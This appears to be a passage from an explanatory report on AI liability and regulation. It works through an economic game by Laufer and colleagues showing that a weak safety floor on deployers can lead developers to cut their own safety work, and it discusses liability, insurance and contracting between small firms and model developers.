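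MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that strict liability and negligence rules create different incentives when the injurer can't pay in full. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm even if it was careful, so the check is worth its price only to a firm with more than about €100,000 to lose. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm pays nothing, so the check removes the whole 4 percent risk of having to pay and is worth its price to a firm with more than about €75,000 to lose. The four-person firm has less than either amount to lose.

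Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined two remedies. A law can require a minimum level of assets, but this may keep out firms that have few assets but make products worth having. Or it can require insurance, which works well when the insurer can observe how careful the insured firm is. Full cover for the four-person firm would cost about €8,000 a year without the check and €2,000 with it, ignoring the insurer's expenses. If the insurer can verify that the firm uses the check, spending €3,000 on the check saves the firm €6,000 in premiums. If the insurer can't, the premium is the same either way, and the firm loses even the €600 incentive to be careful that it had without insurance.

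A deployer's lack of money also affects the developer. A firm with €200,000 at stake would pay up to €6,000 a year for a model that reduced the risk as much as the check does, while the four-person firm would pay up to €600. A developer whose customers are mostly small firms may therefore earn very little by making its model safer.

### Whether contracts could move the work

People often reply that it hardly matters which company the law makes responsible, because companies can make contracts with each other. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree on the cheapest arrangement whoever was liable. In the example of the 200 firms, each could pay the developer €200 towards the €40,000 improvement instead of spending €1,000 on its own check.

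For this to work, the firms have to know that the model omits allergies and that the developer can do something about it. The agreement must also cost each firm less than the €800 it would save, which rules out spending €1,000 on a lawyer. A developer can avoid separate negotiations by selling everyone a safer version for €200 more, but customers will pay more only if they can tell that the version is safer. If the developer publishes the improved model for free, each firm may also wait for the others to pay for the improvement.

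The firms must be able to check that the developer did the work, and to enforce the contract if it didn't. They must also pay for the harm themselves. Missing allergies cause an average of €1,500 of harm per firm each year. If a firm could pay only a tenth of what it owed, its expected liability would be €150, so it would refuse to pay even €200 for the improvement. Patients would gladly pay the €200, but they take no part in the negotiations.

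The contracts small firms get often cap or disclaim the supplier's liability. This may be a sign that the conditions for Coase's argument are missing, although a customer may also have accepted a cap in return for a lower price.

### A game between a developer and a deployer

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others will do, to work out how a developer responds to rules on a deployer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, an earlier version, includes a simpler game in which the two companies invest only in safety. It has four steps:

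1. A regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, for the deployer's finished product, or for both.
2. The developer brings its AI model to some level of safety, *x*, or abandons the project.
3. The deployer raises the finished product to a level *y*, which can't be lower than *x*, or abandons the project.
4. The product earns revenue, and the two companies share it.

If either company abandons the project, both earn nothing. Otherwise each one's earnings are its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety work:

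- The developer earns δ*ry* − *c*₀*x*².
- The deployer earns (1 − δ)*ry* − *c*₁(*y* − *x*)².

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the two companies' costs. Costs rise with the square of the safety work, so doubling the work quadruples the cost. Safety brings in revenue because customers are willing to pay for it.

The model is solved backward, starting with the deployer's choice, which comes last. Without a floor, the deployer adds safety until any more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue, so it stops at (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁. The developer can predict this, and it does the same calculation with its own share and cost, supplying δ*r*/2*c*₀.

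### One case in full

Let *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally. Without rules, the developer raises the product's safety to 0.25 and the deployer raises it to 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49 and sets no minimum for the developer. The product already exceeds 0.49, but the rule gives the developer a reason to do less, because the deployer must reach 0.49 whatever the developer does. If the developer cuts its own work by 0.02, to 0.23, the deployer would like to stop at 0.48 but has to continue to 0.49. The developer saves the cost of 0.02 of safety while the product loses only 0.01, and the developer's earnings rise to 0.1921.

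Any further cut doesn't reduce the developer's revenue, because the deployer makes up the difference. The developer therefore supplies nothing and earns 0.245. The deployer does all the safety work, spends 0.2401 of its 0.245 in revenue, and keeps 0.0049. Its safety work almost doubles, from 0.25 to 0.49, yet the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

| Floor on developer | Floor on finished product | Developer supplies | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
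|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| None | 1 | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A low floor makes the product less safe only if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. A developer earns half the floor if it supplies nothing and 0.1875 if it keeps supplying 0.25, so supplying nothing is more profitable only when the floor is above 0.375. Below that, the developer keeps supplying 0.25 and the rule changes nothing. At 0.50 or higher, the rule guarantees that the product is at least as safe as before. Within the range, safety falls most just above 0.375, by about a quarter.

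A regulator could easily choose a floor in this range. If it wants to avoid controversy, it may set the floor at what the industry already does, perhaps with a small allowance for error. A floor of 0.49 is 98 percent of the level these two companies reached without a rule.

A strict floor on the deployer alone makes the product safer, and a floor of 1 doubles safety. The developer has to supply 0.293 because the deployer would otherwise abandon the project. But the deployer earns nothing, while the developer earns more than twice what it did without rules. This result is most relevant to the charge that rules aimed at deployers burden the weaker party. Above 0.50, a floor on the deployer no longer reduces safety, but the developer takes all the profit.

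The last row of the table shows the same level of safety with a much fairer division. Without rules, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the resulting revenue, so each does too little. Both would earn more if each supplied 0.50, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so. Once the developer has done its part, the deployer earns more by adding only 0.25. If the law requires 0.50 from both, each can do the work knowing that the other must too.

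### The general results

Laufer and colleagues proved that regulation can backfire with other numbers too. In every safety-only game with squared costs where both companies get some of the revenue, there is a minimum safety requirement for the finished product, set somewhat below its unregulated safety level, that makes the product less safe.

The range of such floors depends on the developer's share of the revenue. With the costs used above, a developer that gets half of the revenue responds to floors above 0.375, while one that gets 20 percent responds only to floors above 0.45. The danger is therefore greater when the developer takes most of the revenue, as a large developer with many small customers might.

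They also proved that both companies earn more if the regulator starts from the unregulated levels and raises the developer's floor by a small amount and the finished product's floor by twice as much. In the worked case, floors of 0.26 and 0.52 raise each company's earnings from 0.1875 to 0.1924.

The published version adds performance, so each company decides how capable as well as how safe to make the product. Improving one may change the cost of improving the other. A filter can slow a product down, while better training data may improve both. Laufer and colleagues describe this with an interaction term, which is positive if improving both together costs more than improving each separately. Some floors backfire as long as this term is smaller than each of √(*ab*), *ar*ₛ/*r*ₚ and *br*ₚ/*r*ₛ, where *a* and *b* are the costs of performance and safety, and *r*ₚ and *r*ₛ are what a unit of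 each brings in. Under the same conditions, companies would invest in both without any rule.

(The published theorem puts the backfiring floor just below the developer's own unregulated level. This seems to be a slip for the finished product's level, since a floor just under 0.25 would change nothing in the worked case.)

The theorem about mutual benefit also requires that the interaction term not be too negative. If safety and performance strongly support each other, the market may already reward companies for investing in both, and a rule might make the product safer without making the companies richer.

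Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue after learning of the rule. In the 2025 version, with a floor of 0.49 and shares chosen to maximise the companies' combined earnings, the developer gets 87.75 percent of the revenue and supplies 0.245. The product still ends up at 0.49, and the deployer earns nothing. The published version tested two other bargaining methods, including one that favours the company that earns less, and found that some floors backfired under each. However, the range of floors that backfired was narrow and the loss of safety was modest, while a wider range benefited both companies.

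A more detailed contract could prevent the fall in safety. Suppose the floor is 0.49 and the deployer pays the developer 0.10 to supply 0.25 as before. Safety returns to 0.50, the developer earns 0.2875 instead of 0.245, and the deployer earns 0.0875 instead of 0.0049. Coase's argument therefore holds in the game if the deployer can verify and enforce the developer's promise, which a simple revenue split doesn't allow.

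### Does it matter who is best placed?

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer argues that asking which single company is best placed to prevent harm misses the point, and compares rules on deployers with a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. Under such a law, suppliers might relax their own controls, expecting the restaurants to catch any problem.

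The costs in the game support this view. One company supplying a safety level of 1 alone would spend 1, but two companies supplying half each would spend only 0.5 in total, so no single company is the cheapest cost avoider. This result assumes that each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. It doesn't apply to a task that only one company can perform, such as comparing a summary with the patient's allergy list, and Calabresi's question is still the right one there.

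Laufer's broader point still holds. A regulator that correctly identifies the cheapest cost avoider for one safeguard still has to consider whether other parties will respond by neglecting their own safeguards.

### What the game leaves out

Safety is a single number in the game, and the deployer can replace whatever the developer leaves out. In practice, many safeguards aren't interchangeable. A small firm can't retrain a model to obey standing instructions, so if the developer stops doing that work, the firm may not be able to afford to meet the floor. A deployer can also reduce safety, for example by fine-tuning the model, but the game excludes this possibility.

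The results also depend on what the rule requires. The floor in the game applies to the finished product, so less work by the developer means more for the deployer. Suppose the law instead required the deployer to add at least 0.30 itself, regardless of what the developer did. The developer could no longer shift work to the deployer, because any cut would make the product less safe and reduce the developer's revenue. It would still supply 0.25, and safety would rise to 0.55. The deployer would earn 0.185, only slightly less than before. Some of the EU AI Act's duties on deployers, such as keeping logs, resemble this kind of rule more than a floor on the product.

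Even a rule that requires a specific task can weaken the developer's incentives if the task catches errors the developer would have prevented. If every firm must install a check that catches 90 percent of the allergies a model omits, an improvement to the model prevents only a tenth as many errors in patients' records as before, so the developer has less reason to make it. Patients would still be better off with the check unless the model began to omit more than ten times as many allergies.

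The game doesn't include bystanders. A patient's injury reduces the companies' earnings only if it reduces revenue, so when Laufer and colleagues say that regulation can benefit "all players", they mean the two companies. Suppose each unit of safety also spared patients 1 in harm that the companies never paid for. The best level of safety for the companies and patients combined would then be 2, with each company supplying half. The companies would earn nothing at that level, so they would have good reason to lobby instead for the floors that are best for them, 0.5 and 1.

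The game's main examples have only one developer and one deployer. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition between developers could reduce backfiring, because deployers would prefer a developer that had done more of the safety work. But deployers would have to know which model was safer, and most developers publish little about their models' risks.

The game also assumes that the developer profits from the product. Many developers of open-weight models, and most volunteers who maintain frameworks, receive no share of their users' revenue. In the game, a developer with no share supplies no safety even without a rule, so a floor on the deployer cannot reduce the developer's effort. A floor on the developer would make it abandon the project, because it would have costs but no income. Real volunteers have other reasons to do careful work, but the result supports the worry that strict duties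 on developers could drive them away. The case for floors on both parties is therefore strongest when the developer earns money from the deployer's product.

### Headlines and evidence

Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, quotes Laufer's explanation that a rule on deployers lets the developer "offload the safety burden". The headline is about weak regulation in general, but Laufer and colleagues proved only that some weak rules backfire under certain assumptions. In the worked case, every floor below 0.375 is harmless. They call their findings existence results and say that they shouldn't be read as observations about current AI policy or as direct advice on it.

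They offer comparisons with other industries instead of tests on AI. One comparison is with the two court rulings, on CompuServe and Prodigy, that led to Section 230. Those rulings discouraged precautions, but Prodigy became liable because of its own moderation, and nobody had set a minimum standard for a company downstream.

Laufer and colleagues' comparison with delivery and taxi apps is closer. California's Proposition 22, passed in 2020, gave drivers modest guarantees, including minimum pay during rides, but classified them as independent contractors. The apps' owners spent record amounts campaigning for it. One study they cite estimated that drivers could earn well below the state's minimum wage after accounting for waiting time and expenses. Amazon similarly denied liability for fatal crashes involving firms that delivered its parcels, arguing that the contractors were responsible.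 These cases suggest that large companies may welcome weak rules that leave responsibility with smaller partners. They don't show that such rules backfired by leaving drivers or the public worse off than they would have been with no rule.

Laufer and colleagues cite related theoretical work. In a game by Xu and others, several deployers compete and greater openness can backfire. In a 1993 analysis by Viscusi and Moore, product liability doesn't necessarily discourage a firm from innovating. Neither study tests whether AI developers cut their safety work when the law regulates their customers. A direct test would compare what developers spent on safety before and after such a rule took effect, preferably alongside similar developers whose customers the rule didn't cover.

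A weak rule can also affect later rules, an effect missing from the game because its regulator acts only once. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* notes that a weak law may make people more open to a stronger one, or may persuade them that they already have enough regulation, and finds the evidence unclear on which is more likely. A floor of 0.49 that lowered safety for two years might still have been worth adopting if it then led to floors of 0.5 and 1.
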